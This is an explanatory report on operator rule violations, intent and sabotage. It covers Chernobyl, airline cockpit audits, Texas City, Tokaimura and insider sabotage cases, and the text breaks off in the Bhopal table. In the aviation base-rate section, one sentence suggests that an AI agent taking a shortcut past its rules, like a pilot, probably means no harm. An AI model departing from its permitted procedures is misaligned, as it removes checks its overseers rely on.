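### Why the reactor was unstable at low power

Reactivity measures whether a chain reaction is growing or dying down. If it is positive, power rises. Operators adjust it with control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction when they enter the core.

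In the RBMK, the reactor design used at Chernobyl, water flows up through almost 1,700 tubes that contain the fuel, and some of it boils. The graphite around the tubes sustains the chain reaction, while the water mostly absorbs neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so reactivity rises as more water boils. Engineers call steam bubbles voids and this effect a positive void coefficient. The effect can reinforce itself, because more power makes more steam, which raises power further.

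Hotter fuel has the opposite effect and lowers reactivity. According to INSAG-1, the fuel effect is the stronger one at full power, but the steam effect normally wins below about 20% of full power. The reactor produced 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat at full power, so this happens at around 640 MW. (All power levels here refer to heat, not electricity.)

The steam effect also grew as the fuel aged. Physicists measure it in units of β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. This delay makes a reactor controllable. If reactivity exceeds β, the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a second. Losing all the cooling water would have lowered reactivity by 2β with fresh fuel but raised it by 4β to 5β with older fuel. The designers had calculated that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down. Unit 4 had mostly old fuel in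 April 1986, and operators had removed all but one of the extra absorbers that steady a new core.

Xenon-135, a by-product of the chain reaction, strongly absorbs neutrons. At steady power, neutrons destroy it about as fast as it forms. After power drops, xenon keeps forming for hours, but there are fewer neutrons to destroy it, so it builds up and lowers power further. To keep the reactor running, operators must pull out control rods.

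The operating reactivity margin (ORM) is the amount of control rod left in the core, counted in standard rods. The reactor had 211 rods. The crew needed the chief engineer's permission to run with an ORM below 26, and had to shut the reactor down immediately if it fell to 15.

The control rods had a serious flaw. Most had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod like this was fully withdrawn, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so reactivity there rose at first. A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully.

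The flaw was worst when the ORM was low, because more rods then started from the top. In calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown lowered reactivity strongly with an ORM of about 30, but by less than β in the first six seconds with an ORM of 15. With an ORM of 7, the shutdown raised reactivity for the first eight seconds.

### The test

The operators began to reduce power at about 01:00 on 25 April. At 14:00, with the reactor at half power, they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, which injects water if a pipe breaks. The regional grid controller then asked for more electricity, so they postponed the test and did not resume the power reduction until 23:10. A new shift took over at midnight.

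At 00:28, with power at about 500 MW, an engineer switched from one automatic control system to another, and power fell to about 30 MW. INSAG-1 blames an operator who forgot to enter a setting. INSAG-7 withdraws this charge, because the cause is unknown and the control system may not have worked properly. The fall in power looked like a slip to James Reason, but that is now less certain.

Xenon was building up, so the crew had to withdraw more rods to raise the power again. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 MW, and they went ahead although the test plan called for 700 to 1,000 MW. They also switched on two spare cooling pumps, for a total of eight. The extra flow left less steam in the core, which lowered reactivity, so they had to withdraw still more rods.

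The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew cut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight pumps slowed along with the turbine. Over the next 36 seconds the flow of water fell by 10% to 15%, but the Soviet commission found no increase in power that the automatic controls couldn't handle. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power had passed 530 MW and was rising fast. By the usual estimates, it reached at least 100 times full power. Fuel disintegrated, steam burst the tubes and lifted the reactor's cover, and the control rods jammed partway down.

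Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. According to the Soviet account of 1986, power was already rising when the operator pressed the button. INSAG now thinks the rods probably made the decisive contribution. In an extract from his book *Reactor Accidents* in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, David Mosey regards the question as open. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button.

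### The charges of 1986 and what became of them

The table sets six charges from INSAG-1 against the findings in INSAG-7. "Commission" means the Soviet commission of 1991, which sometimes disagreed with INSAG.

| Charge in 1986 | Was there a rule, and did the crew break it? | Did the crew know? | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the emergency cooling | INSAG: the chief engineer could allow it, and did. Commission: it broke the operating procedures. | Yes. It was a step in the test plan. | No |
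| Ran the reactor below 700 MW | No rule forbade it, but the crew departed from the test plan. | Yes | Probably, because the reactor was less stable at low power |
| Ran eight pumps | No rule forbade it, and the test plan required it. The flow through some pumps exceeded a limit. | Yes for the number of pumps; unclear for the excess flow | Disputed |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown for loss of both turbines | The procedures required this at low power, so the crew complied. | Yes | Probably not. The shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. |
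| Disabled the steam-drum protection | Pressure: the rules allowed the new setting. Water level: the crew did not reset the trip as required, but a second trip stayed active. | Yes for pressure; unclear for water level | No |
| Let the ORM fall too low | Yes. The limit was 15, and the ORM was about 8 at the time of the test. | Probably not | Yes, more than any other breach |

In 1986, INSAG thought the crew had blocked the turbine shutdown signal at 01:23:04, as the test began, and that the signal would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 puts the blocking at 00:43, in line with the procedures. Blocking the signal probably made no difference to the outcome, because it would have dropped the same faulty control rods into the same unstable core 36 seconds before an operator did so by hand.

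The decision to run eight pumps was not a breach, because the test plan called for them, but their effect on the accident is disputed. INSAG argues that the high flow brought water into the core close to its boiling point, so that a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam. The commission thinks the extra flow, if anything, held the surge back.

The commission itself listed four breaches of written rules: the low ORM, the disconnected cooling, the water-level setting and the excess flow through some pumps. It concluded that the disconnected cooling and the changed settings had no effect on the accident. The low ORM did affect it, because it left so many rods at the top.

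### The low reactivity margin

The commission found that nobody in the control room had the figure for the operating reactivity margin (ORM) just before the test. At 01:22:30 the computer only recorded the reactor's readings on magnetic tape, and engineers at the Smolensk nuclear plant calculated the ORM of 8 from that tape after the accident. INSAG-1 instead describes an operator who read on a computer printout just before the test that he had half the required margin and carried on, which would have been a plain violation.

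The control desk had no ORM display. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres away, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result and became unreliable around the time of the test. An operator could also have estimated the ORM by reading the depth of each partly inserted rod and adding up the results. INSAG thinks the operator probably knew that the xenon was reducing the margin. It is fair to criticise the crew for not stopping to check, but failing to check is much weaker evidence of intent than ignoring a printout.

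The crew also had little reason to think the limit mattered for safety. The operating procedures treated the ORM as a way to keep power evenly spread through a very large core, and did not list it among the important parameters. No alarm sounded when it fell too low. An operator who knew it had dropped to 8 would have expected the reactor to be awkward to control, but would not have expected the shutdown system to raise the power.

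The commission believed that from about 00:30 the crew could no longer have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If the commission was right, an operator who discovered the breach at 01:00 and shut the reactor down at once, as the rule required, might have caused the same disaster.

The ORM had also fallen below the limit the previous morning. It stood at 13.2 at 07:10 on 25 April, and the crew kept the reactor running below the limit until about 13:30. The commission assumes that this breach was deliberate, but the crew may have believed that the true margin was above 15, because the computer program was leaving out 12 rods and an engineer had noted the fault in the log. The ORM had recovered to 26 by 23:10, and the episode did not contribute to the accident.

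### The changed test and the disconnected cooling

INSAG-7 most strongly criticizes the decision to run the test at 200 MW. It argues that the state of the reactor kept the crew from getting back to 700 MW, and that they should have stopped instead of changing the plan on the spot. Below 10% of full power, the automatic controls that used detectors inside the core did not work. The operators had to rely on detectors outside the core, which could not show how power was distributed within it. At 200 MW, or 6% of full power, they were working largely by experience and intuition, in conditions that few of them had met before.

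Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, gave a different explanation in a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International. He had written the test plan, and he chose 700 MW because he also expected to check the main safety valves, which takes a lot of steam. After the power fell, he accepted 200 MW because it was enough for the turbine test, not because the crew could go no higher. By his account, the departure from the plan was more deliberate but less reckless, since he thought the 700 MW figure had nothing to do with safety.

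The operating procedures partly support Dyatlov. They set no minimum power, and after certain faults they required crews to reduce power to between 200 and 300 MW, with no time limit. But INSAG's objection applies even without a ban on low power, because a crew that cannot reach the planned conditions for a test no longer knows whether the plan is safe. Reviewing the plan would only have delayed the test. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, while Dyatlov maintained that the reactor could have exploded at that level too.

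Disconnecting the cooling system is a clearer case of disregard for safety, even though it had no effect on the accident. The chief engineer had approved it for the test. When the grid controller postponed the test, the crew left the system off and ran the reactor without it for about 11 hours. INSAG argues that this would have been within the rules only if the long wait had been part of the plan, which it was not. Soviet experts told INSAG in 1986 that the test did not require disconnecting the system.

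### Dyatlov's defence and INSAG's answer

Dyatlov was in the control room during the accident, where he suffered severe burns and received a large radiation dose. He went to prison in December 1986 and was released in October 1990 because of poor health. In his Nuclear Engineering International article, he argues that the design alone was to blame, since the emergency shutdown system blew up the reactor. By his account, the operator pressed the shutdown button calmly because the work was finished. He asks how a crew could make up for design faults that nobody had told them about.

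He accepts that the crew overlooked the fall in the ORM from 15 rods to 8, but he calculates that the fall hardly mattered. A change of 25 rods alters the effect of steam on reactivity by 0.5 percentage points, so the missing 7 rods added 7/25 × 0.5 = 0.14 points to an effect that was already 2.5% to 3%.

Dyatlov had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and his sum leaves out how a low ORM changed the rods' effect on reactivity. In calculations made after the accident, the rods lowered reactivity from the start when the ORM was 15, but raised it for eight seconds when the ORM was 7. The missing rods therefore mattered more than he allows, though only because of the flaw in the design.

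His broader argument is supported by the commission's findings, which describe how the reactor could have reached much the same state without any mistake by the crew. If an automatic system had cut the reactor from full power to between 200 and 300 MW, xenon could have brought the ORM below 15 within about an hour. Any attempt to shut down after that could have ended the same way.

INSAG accepts much of the case against the design but does not clear the operators. It argues that raising almost all the rods to the top would have weakened the emergency shutdown even with sound rods, because they would have needed time to reach the part of the core where they work best. It believes a responsible crew should have known this without a special warning. The commission notes, however, that operators of another common Soviet reactor, the WWER, were allowed to withdraw their rods completely.

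INSAG attributes the crew's conduct to a poor "safety culture", a term it had coined in its first report for the priority that everyone at a plant, from managers down, should give to safety. It makes the same criticism of the designers and regulators. In the extract from his book, Mosey considers the continued emphasis on operator error unfair and not very useful, because the crew worked in an industry that put electricity production first. The commission adds that the system of bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to choose production over safety when the two conflicted.

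These positions conflict less than their proponents suggest. The reactor's design explains why the crew's actions led to an explosion, and the plant's safety culture helps explain why the crew carried on. A poor safety culture makes carelessness about rules more likely, but it does not show that the crew recognised a serious danger and accepted it.

### Who supplied the evidence

The 1986 charges against the operators came almost entirely from Soviet officials. INSAG-7 concedes that in 1986 INSAG lacked the evidence to examine the plant's rules, so it could not check whether the operators had broken them. The supposed ban on running below 700 MW came from remarks that Soviet experts made in the week after the Vienna meeting. Dyatlov correctly complained that INSAG had accused people of violating documents it had never seen.

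Soviet specialists already had a different explanation. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, a group head at the Kurchatov Institute, which was the reactor's scientific manager, wrote to the institute's director blaming the design of the core and not the operating staff. At the end of May, experts from the power ministry listed the faulty rods, the positive void coefficient and the low ORM among the causes. But in June, according to the commission, a council chaired by the Kurchatov director attributed the accident to operator error alone. The delegation took that version to Vienna in August and did not mention that the rods could raise reactivity.

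All of these parties had something to protect. The Kurchatov Institute shared responsibility for the design, and the power ministry ran the plants. The commission's best argument against the official version is therefore that, within about six weeks of the accident, the Soviet authorities announced plans to keep the rods partly inserted, add fixed absorbers and double the minimum ORM to 30. These changes make little sense if the operators were the only problem.

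In 1986, a researcher counting disasters caused by violations would have included Chernobyl without hesitation. By 1992, INSAG had seen two further Soviet reports and learned about the control rods, so the researcher would have had to ask whether the violations caused the explosion or only preceded it. INSAG warned that more information could change the assessment again.

### What the crew intended

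No evidence suggests that anyone in the control room wanted to damage the reactor. The Kurchatov Institute considered sabotage with explosives as one of 13 possible causes, but rejected it because an explosion that broke the cooling pipes would have produced different readings of pressure and water level. Later inspections found no damage to the pipework that could have started the accident.

The crew did most of the disputed acts deliberately, to complete the test, but some of these acts complied with the procedures and so were not violations. Running the test at 200 MW violated the test plan. Leaving the emergency cooling off for 11 hours was probably a violation too, since the approval covered the test, not a long wait at half power. The low ORM during the test was more likely an error, because the crew probably didn't know it was below the limit.

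The operators also had not been warned about the effect of the rods, which engineers had observed in late 1983 while starting up Unit 4 itself and another reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. In early 1984, the design organisation told every plant with RBMK reactors that it intended to limit how many rods crews could withdraw completely. It never imposed the limit, and the operating procedures did not change. Someone at Chernobyl may therefore have heard about the problem, but the commission found that operating staff did not know that a low ORM could disable the emergency shutdown.

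The designers' decisions do not count as deliberate operator actions. Like the crew, the designers did not expect a disaster, but there is better evidence that they knew about a specific danger than that the crew did. According to the commission, they knew about the rod defect and about proposals to fix it, but had not worked out how bad the consequences could be.

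## How often do operators break rules without a disaster?

Cockpit observers report that flight crews knowingly break at least one rule on 40% to 50% of normal flights, and almost all of these flights end safely. A violation in an accident report therefore proves little by itself, because investigators would also find many on uneventful flights if they looked as hard. To tell whether breaking a rule makes an accident more likely, we need to know how often crews break it when nothing goes wrong.

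### Comparing accidents with normal flights

Epidemiologists make this kind of comparison with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose crews broke a rule on 70% of accident flights and on 50% of normal ones (both figures are illustrative). The odds of a violation are then 0.7/0.3 on accident flights and 0.5/0.5 on normal flights, and the odds ratio is the first divided by the second:

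(0.7/0.3) / (0.5/0.5) ≈ 2.3

Accidents are so rare that this is also about how many times more likely an accident is on a flight with a violation. If there is one accident per million flights, the half of those flights with a violation account for 0.7 accidents, or 1.4 per million, and the other half account for 0.3, or 0.6 per million. If violations caused the whole difference, stopping them would cut the accident rate from 1 to 0.6 per million flights, or by 40%. That would be a large gain, but much less than the 70% someone might expect from accident reports alone.

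The ratio doesn't show that violations cause accidents. A tired crew may be more likely both to skip a checklist and to misjudge a landing, and making them read the checklist would not make them less tired.

### Observers in the cockpit

The best figures for normal flights come from the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) traces the method to 1994, when Delta Air Lines asked University of Texas researchers to find out whether pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. The researchers later began recording crews' errors too.

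A trained observer sits in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, and notes each error, how the crew responds and what happens as a result. Crews take part voluntarily, the records are anonymous, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. At Continental Airlines, most observers were the airline's own pilots. They took a two-day course and reviewed their first few flights with the trainers, so that everyone applied the same standards.

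Other safety programmes are less useful for estimating a base rate because, as the FAA, the American aviation regulator, points out, they start from an outcome, such as an unusual reading in the flight data or an event a pilot reported. LOSA also covers flights on which nothing notable happened.

Pilots know the observer is there, so they probably follow the rules more closely than usual. Even so, *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that some crews openly discuss breaking a procedure before they do it. *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* (Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues) describes one airline fleet in which crews often left checklists unfinished or unused. Neither the airline's own checks nor government inspections had suggested a problem.

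The auditors call a violation an "intentional noncompliance error", and they have to infer intention from behaviour. For example, if a crew misses the same altitude call four or five times in one phase of flight, the auditor records a single intentional error. James Klinect, who runs the company that conducts the audits, concedes this method is imperfect.

### What the audits found

The original figures come from about 320 flights at three airlines between July 1997 and November 1998. Observers recorded an average of 1.84 errors per flight. Helmreich and colleagues called an error consequential if it led to another error or needlessly put the aircraft in a riskier state, such as an unstable approach. The last column of the table combines their two sets of percentages.

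| Type of error | Share of all errors | How often it was consequential | Share of all consequential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 54% | 2% | 7% |
| Procedural: the crew tried to follow the procedure but got it wrong | 29% | 23% | 46% |
| Communication | 6% | 13% | 5% |
| Proficiency: the crew lacked knowledge or skill | 5% | 69% | 24% |
| Decision: the crew took a needless risk that no procedure covered | 6% | 43% | 18% |

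Violations made up more than half of the errors but only about 7% of the consequential ones. Helmreich and colleagues credit pilots with good judgement about which rules they can safely break. But there was only about one violation per flight, so the 2% of violations that were consequential amounts to around six events.

The 54% is a share of errors, not of flights. In a later archive of more than 20,000 observed flights at over 70 airlines, observers had recorded at least one violation on 49% of flights by 2013, according to Werfelman. Common violations were reciting a checklist from memory and leaving out altitude calls.

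The newest comparable figure is slightly lower. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) found violations on 40% of 700 audited flights by the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command between 2019 and 2023. The Command's crews fly military aircraft under military rules, so the difference from the airline figure may not reflect a change over time.

Rates also vary a lot within a single company. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, compared four fleets at one airline and found that violations made up from 17% to 53% of errors. An accident study should therefore compare the accident flight with normal flights from the same fleet, if possible.

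Rule violations are too common to be a useful sign of sabotage. Airliners have had about one confirmed or suspected deliberate crash per 140 million flights. If crews break a rule on 49% of flights, there are nearly 70 million flights with a violation for every such crash. A pilot who breaks a rule therefore almost never means harm, and the same could be true of an AI agent that takes a shortcut.

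### Do crews who break rules make more mistakes?

Crews who break rules make more mistakes on average. Helmreich (2000), in *On error management*, reported that teams that violated procedures were 1.4 times as likely to commit other types of error. The gap is wider in the later archive, where crews averaged 2.1 unintentional errors on flights without a violation, 3.9 on flights with one and 7.5 on flights with two or more.

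All three groups of flights had about the same average number of threats, such as bad weather or awkward instructions from controllers, so flight difficulty probably doesn't explain the link between violations and mistakes. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. A strict observer may record more violations and more mistakes. Observers also treat repeated lapses as intentional, so a forgetful crew can end up in the violation group because of its mistakes.

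Sometimes a violation clearly leads to a mistake. In one of the original audits, a first officer ran the after-takeoff checklist from memory, and the captain noticed but did not object. The first officer then forgot to retract the landing gear.

In the original audits, 2% of violations had consequences, but Klinect put the figure at about 20% in the larger archive. Chance can't explain the gap, since a true rate of 20% would have produced about 60 consequential violations in the original audits, not six. The original audits recorded errors on 64% of flights and the later archive recorded them on nearly all, so observers may have become more thorough. Even at the higher rate, about four in five violations had no recorded consequences. Cord and Powell found that 10% of all flights had at least one mismanaged violation, meaning one that the crew failed to notice, contain or correct. Those flights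 were a quarter of the flights with any violation.

### Violations in accident studies

The most quoted figure for accidents comes from Flight Safety Foundation's *Killers in Aviation* (1998), in which Ratan Khatwa and Robert Helmreich examined 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents. They identified deliberate failure to follow procedures as a causal factor in 40% of them. The US National Business Aviation Association (2015) concluded that these accidents would not have happened if the crews had always followed standard procedures.

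That may be true of the individual accidents, but it doesn't show how dangerous violations are in general. Khatwa and Helmreich found an average of ten causal factors per case, and removing one of the others might have prevented the same accident. If we compare their 40% with the 49% of normal flights in the LOSA archive, the odds ratio is (0.40/0.60) / (0.49/0.51), or about 0.7. Taken literally, this would mean breaking rules makes flying safer.

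More likely, the two figures measure different things. Khatwa and Helmreich counted a violation only if it helped cause the accident, while LOSA observers record every violation they see. If a crew recited a checklist from memory and later hit a hill for an unrelated reason, the violation would count under LOSA's method but not under Khatwa and Helmreich's.

The same volume includes a better comparison, though not of violations. It used one checklist of crew behaviour for 82 accidents and incidents and about 3,300 normal flights. Vigilance was poor in 70% of the accidents and incidents, while each kind of poor behaviour on the checklist appeared on 15% to 25% of normal flights. Those figures give an odds ratio of 7 to 13 for poor vigilance. However, the people who rated the accidents knew how the flights had ended, and knowing that a flight ended badly makes the crew's vigilance look worse.

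Many other accident studies use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a coding scheme based on James Reason's work. It keeps two of Reason's types of violation, routine and exceptional (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, 2006). *Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2001), by the scheme's inventors, Wiegmann and Shappell, found violations in about 27% of 119 American accidents. *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents* (2005) found them in about 14% of American general aviation accidents.

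These shares are even further below the LOSA figure for normal flights, for much the same reason. The coders worked from the causes investigators had listed, so their data left out most harmless violations.

HFACS studies are more informative about severity, because they can compare accidents with one another. *Unsafe Acts* (Darby, 2012) reports that in a study of serious accidents in Alaska, those involving violations were the deadliest, though skill errors were more common. This suggests that violations make accidents worse, but it does not show how often a violation leads to an accident.

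### Earlier start-ups at Texas City

Industrial plants rarely have observers like LOSA's, but their control computers can record normal work. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. For its 2007 final report, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) used the refinery's computer records to check how crews had started the same equipment before.

Operators were restarting a tower about 170 feet tall that separates lighter liquids from heavier ones. The written procedure required them to fill the bottom to 50% on the level gauge, about 6.5 feet. The night shift filled it to 99%. In the morning the day shift pumped in more liquid but kept the outlet valve closed for about three hours. The level reached roughly 158 feet, while a faulty gauge showed it below 10 feet and falling. Liquid overflowed through the relief valves into a vent stack and out into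 the open, where the vapour ignited.

The CSB looked at just under twenty earlier start-ups, going back to April 2000. In most of them, operators had also filled the tower beyond the range of the gauge. They did this because a sudden drop in the level could interrupt the flow to a furnace and damage the furnace. Managers certified the procedure as up to date every year without changing it to match what crews did, and BP did not investigate the earlier start-ups as near misses.

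Given these records, the violation alone is weak evidence that overfilling contributed to the disaster. If operators overfilled the tower in 80% of start-ups (an illustrative figure), there would be an 80% chance that they did so on the day of the disaster, even if overfilling had no effect. The case against overfilling therefore rests on engineering. Once the liquid rose above the gauge's range, operators could no longer see how high it was, and they needed that safeguard when the outlet stayed closed. Earlier crews had lost it too, but they let the liquid out in time.

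### The shortcut at Tokaimura

At Tokaimura in Japan, workers extended a shortcut that had been harmless for years. On 30 September 1999, three workers at a nuclear fuel plant run by JCO accidentally started a chain reaction in a tank of uranium solution. The reaction continued for about 20 hours, and two of the workers later died of radiation injuries. A committee of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission reported on the accident that December.

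A chain reaction depends on both the amount of uranium and the shape of its container. Many neutrons escape through the sides of a tall, narrow column before they can split another atom, while more of them stay in the solution in a wide tank. JCO's licence required safely shaped equipment for part of the process and limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium.

For several years, workers had saved time by dissolving the uranium powder in steel buckets. JCO had written this method into its manual without the regulator's approval. In September 1999 the crew went further and poured the solution straight into a wide tank, bypassing the narrow column that the manual still required. They added seven batches totaling about 16.6 kilograms, nearly seven times the limit.

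The bucket method was common and had not caused an accident, so its record would have made the process look safe. Switching to the wide tank and adding extra batches removed the protection that had prevented an accident. Nothing suggests that the workers wanted to cause harm. They had little training in how chain reactions start and probably did not understand what the column was for.

### How a shortcut comes to seem safe

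Sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had found hot gas damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they accepted that amount of damage as normal and judged the next flight against it.

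A shortcut at work can become normal in the same way. Someone short of time skips a step and notices the time saved but not any added risk, so the step seems unnecessary. Colleagues copy the shortcut, newcomers learn it as the ordinary way to do the job, and the next person in a hurry skips another step.

A safe outcome is some evidence that a shortcut is safe, but only weak evidence. If a shortcut causes a disaster with probability p each time, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, a crew has about a 60% chance of using the shortcut 50 times without a disaster, even though a 1% risk of disaster each time would be intolerable. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, which they did not at Tokaimura.

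Vaughan's account applies to more than violations. She found that the people who approved the Challenger launch had largely followed NASA's rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted. Much of the evidence for her theory comes from histories of disasters, and organisations may also get used to many departures that never hurt anyone. The LOSA figures measure how common violations are, but a single audit cannot show whether they are increasing.

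### When the procedure is at fault

Cord and Powell view rule-breaking more favourably, as a sign of a flawed process. If many competent crews skip the same checklist item, the item may be useless or in the wrong place. The British Rail shunters are an extreme case, because they could fasten some couplings only by breaking a rule. At Texas City, too, the operators were protecting the furnace from a hazard that the written procedure handled badly.

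Helmreich and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that many violations may mean an airline has too many procedures or overly complex ones, and that each well-meant addition can make crews take the rest less seriously. But they think that no organisation can function safely if its staff widely disregard the rules, and that poor procedures and a careless culture usually occur together.

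A sensible departure from the rules can still be a problem, as one of Klinect's examples shows. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots on the approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and they selected 126 knots. Stabilising the approach early is good practice, but the captain never told the controller about the change, and the controller was relying on the higher speed to plan the traffic. The captain could have got the same benefit by asking for a lower speed.

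If bad procedures are the main cause of violations, improving the procedures should reduce violations. Air Mobility Command has simplified checklists and changed aircraft systems in response to its audits, but Cord and Powell give no figures on whether crews then broke fewer rules. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm mention an airline that cut unstable approaches by 70% after changing its approach procedures. That result supports the idea that redesigning procedures makes flying safer, but it doesn't establish that violations fell, because an unstable approach can result from poor handling as well as from a violation.

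## How often do staff sabotage industrial plants?

Employees and contractors sometimes sabotage industrial sites, but nobody knows how often this happens per plant-year. The best-documented cases caused no deaths. The nearest equivalent to a pilot who crashes on purpose is a train driver who deliberately derailed his locomotive in Los Angeles in 2020. The largest uncertainty is whether sabotage caused the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The plant's American parent company blames an employee.

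Most of the people in these cases were insiders other than operators, but their acts count as sabotage here by the same test.

### Cases with a confession or a conviction

On 31 March 2020 a train driver at the Port of Los Angeles ran a locomotive at full speed off the end of the track towards the Mercy, a navy hospital ship there to relieve the city's hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. The locomotive stopped more than 250 yards from the ship, according to Michigan Public (2020), and nobody was hurt. The damage came to $755,880, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former San Pedro Train Engineer Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*.

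The driver admitted the act in his first police interview. He said he distrusted the ship's purpose, wanted to "wake people up" and had not planned the attack in advance. He pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge and was sentenced to three years in prison. The evidence of intent is very strong, and he needed the crash because he was counting on the media attention it would bring.

The most expensive confirmed case was at Koeberg, a nuclear power station near Cape Town, where four bombs exploded in December 1982, before the plant had started up. According to *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015), the bomber was a draftsman for one of the contractors. He had stolen building plans and taken them to the African National Congress, the banned movement fighting apartheid, which then asked him to carry out the attack. He meant the bombs to go off when the plant was deserted, and nobody died.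 Repairs cost almost 500 million rand, and the plant opened about 18 months late.

The ANC claimed responsibility the next day, but the public did not learn who the bomber was until 1995. South Africa's Truth Commission (1999) granted him amnesty after finding that the attack was "clearly politically motivated". Amnesty was available only for political acts, so he had a reason to call the attack political, but the ANC's prompt claim supports his account. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) suggests that the attack was meant to send a message to management, but the government was a more plausible target for the message, since the ANC was attacking state energy facilities across the country.

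In May 1979, staff at the Surry nuclear power station in Virginia found that someone had tampered with 62 of 64 new fuel elements. The fuel was not yet radioactive, and the company thought the damage was slight, according to NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant*. A month later, two employees training as reactor operators said at a press conference that they had done it to draw attention to safety problems. The Texas Observer (1981) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated and refuted most of their claims.

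A jury convicted both men of intentionally damaging a facility that supplies electricity, and they received the minimum sentence of two years each. The judge threw out several other charges, including breaking and entering, mainly because the company had authorised both men to enter the plant's vital areas without an escort, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-12A, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). Laws against breaking in, like reinforced cockpit doors, offer little protection against people who are already allowed inside.

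The sewage releases in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000 are a less direct case, because the culprit had already left his job. He had been site supervisor for the contractor that installed the sewage control system. He resigned in December 1999, and the council rejected his job application in January. Over the next few months he used stolen equipment to send false commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, according to Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. The spill killed marine life, but there were no reported human casualties. It cost the council A$176,000 and the contractor more than A$500,000, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

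Nobody saw him do it, and at his trial he argued that system faults or mistakes by council staff could have caused some of the false messages. But the evidence against him was strong. Police had stopped his car on the night of the last intrusion and found the contractor's equipment in it, set to the same identification number the intruder had just used. A jury found him guilty on 30 counts, and he received two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss write that his appeal failed, but the case history in Queensland Judgments (2002) shows that the court set aside six convictions and left the sentence in place.

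### The unsolved case at Doel

Investigators are fairly sure that someone sabotaged the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, but they do not know who. On 5 August 2014, about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil drained from the steam turbine of the plant's fourth reactor in 37 minutes. The reactor shut down automatically, and nobody was reported hurt. The turbine, which is outside the nuclear part of the plant, was seriously damaged. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* gives an early repair estimate of €30 million, and The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* gives a later figure of more than €100 million.

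Belgium's nuclear regulator concluded that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention", as Nuclear Engineering International (2014) reported. This does not establish that anyone meant to cause damage, because a worker could have released the oil deliberately in the mistaken belief that it was necessary. Nobody has admitted to such a mistake, which makes sabotage more likely, but a worker who had made such an expensive mistake would also have reason to keep quiet.

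Prosecutors treat the Doel 4 case as sabotage. They say an employee or subcontractor must have done it, because no one else had access to the area, and that others may have helped. Investigators considered terrorism among other motives, but after years they had not identified anyone, and the police have since appealed to the public for witnesses. The case is good evidence that an insider can put a large reactor out of service for months without being identified, but the motive remains unknown.

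### Bhopal

In the early hours of 3 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal that belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths. The Wikipedia article *Bhopal disaster* cites other estimates of about 8,000 deaths within two weeks and at least as many since.

Most experts agree that about a tonne of water got into a tank holding some 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, an ingredient of the pesticide, and set off a runaway reaction. They disagree about how the water got in. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014), an article by a chemical engineer, sets out four theories.

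| Theory | How the water got in | Type of act | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | Workers cleaned a filter more than 100 metres away without fitting a barrier, and water ran back through shared pipes | Error or violation, depending on whether they knew the barrier was required | The water pressure was low, there were closed valves in the way, and a shared pipe was dry two months later |
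| Sabotage | An employee connected a water hose to the tank | Sabotage | The evidence is circumstantial, and everyone on the shift disputes it |
| Slow contamination | Water and other substances seeped in over several weeks | Poor maintenance, with no single act | Chemists reproduced the tank's residue with a single dose of water, though this does not exclude slower entry |
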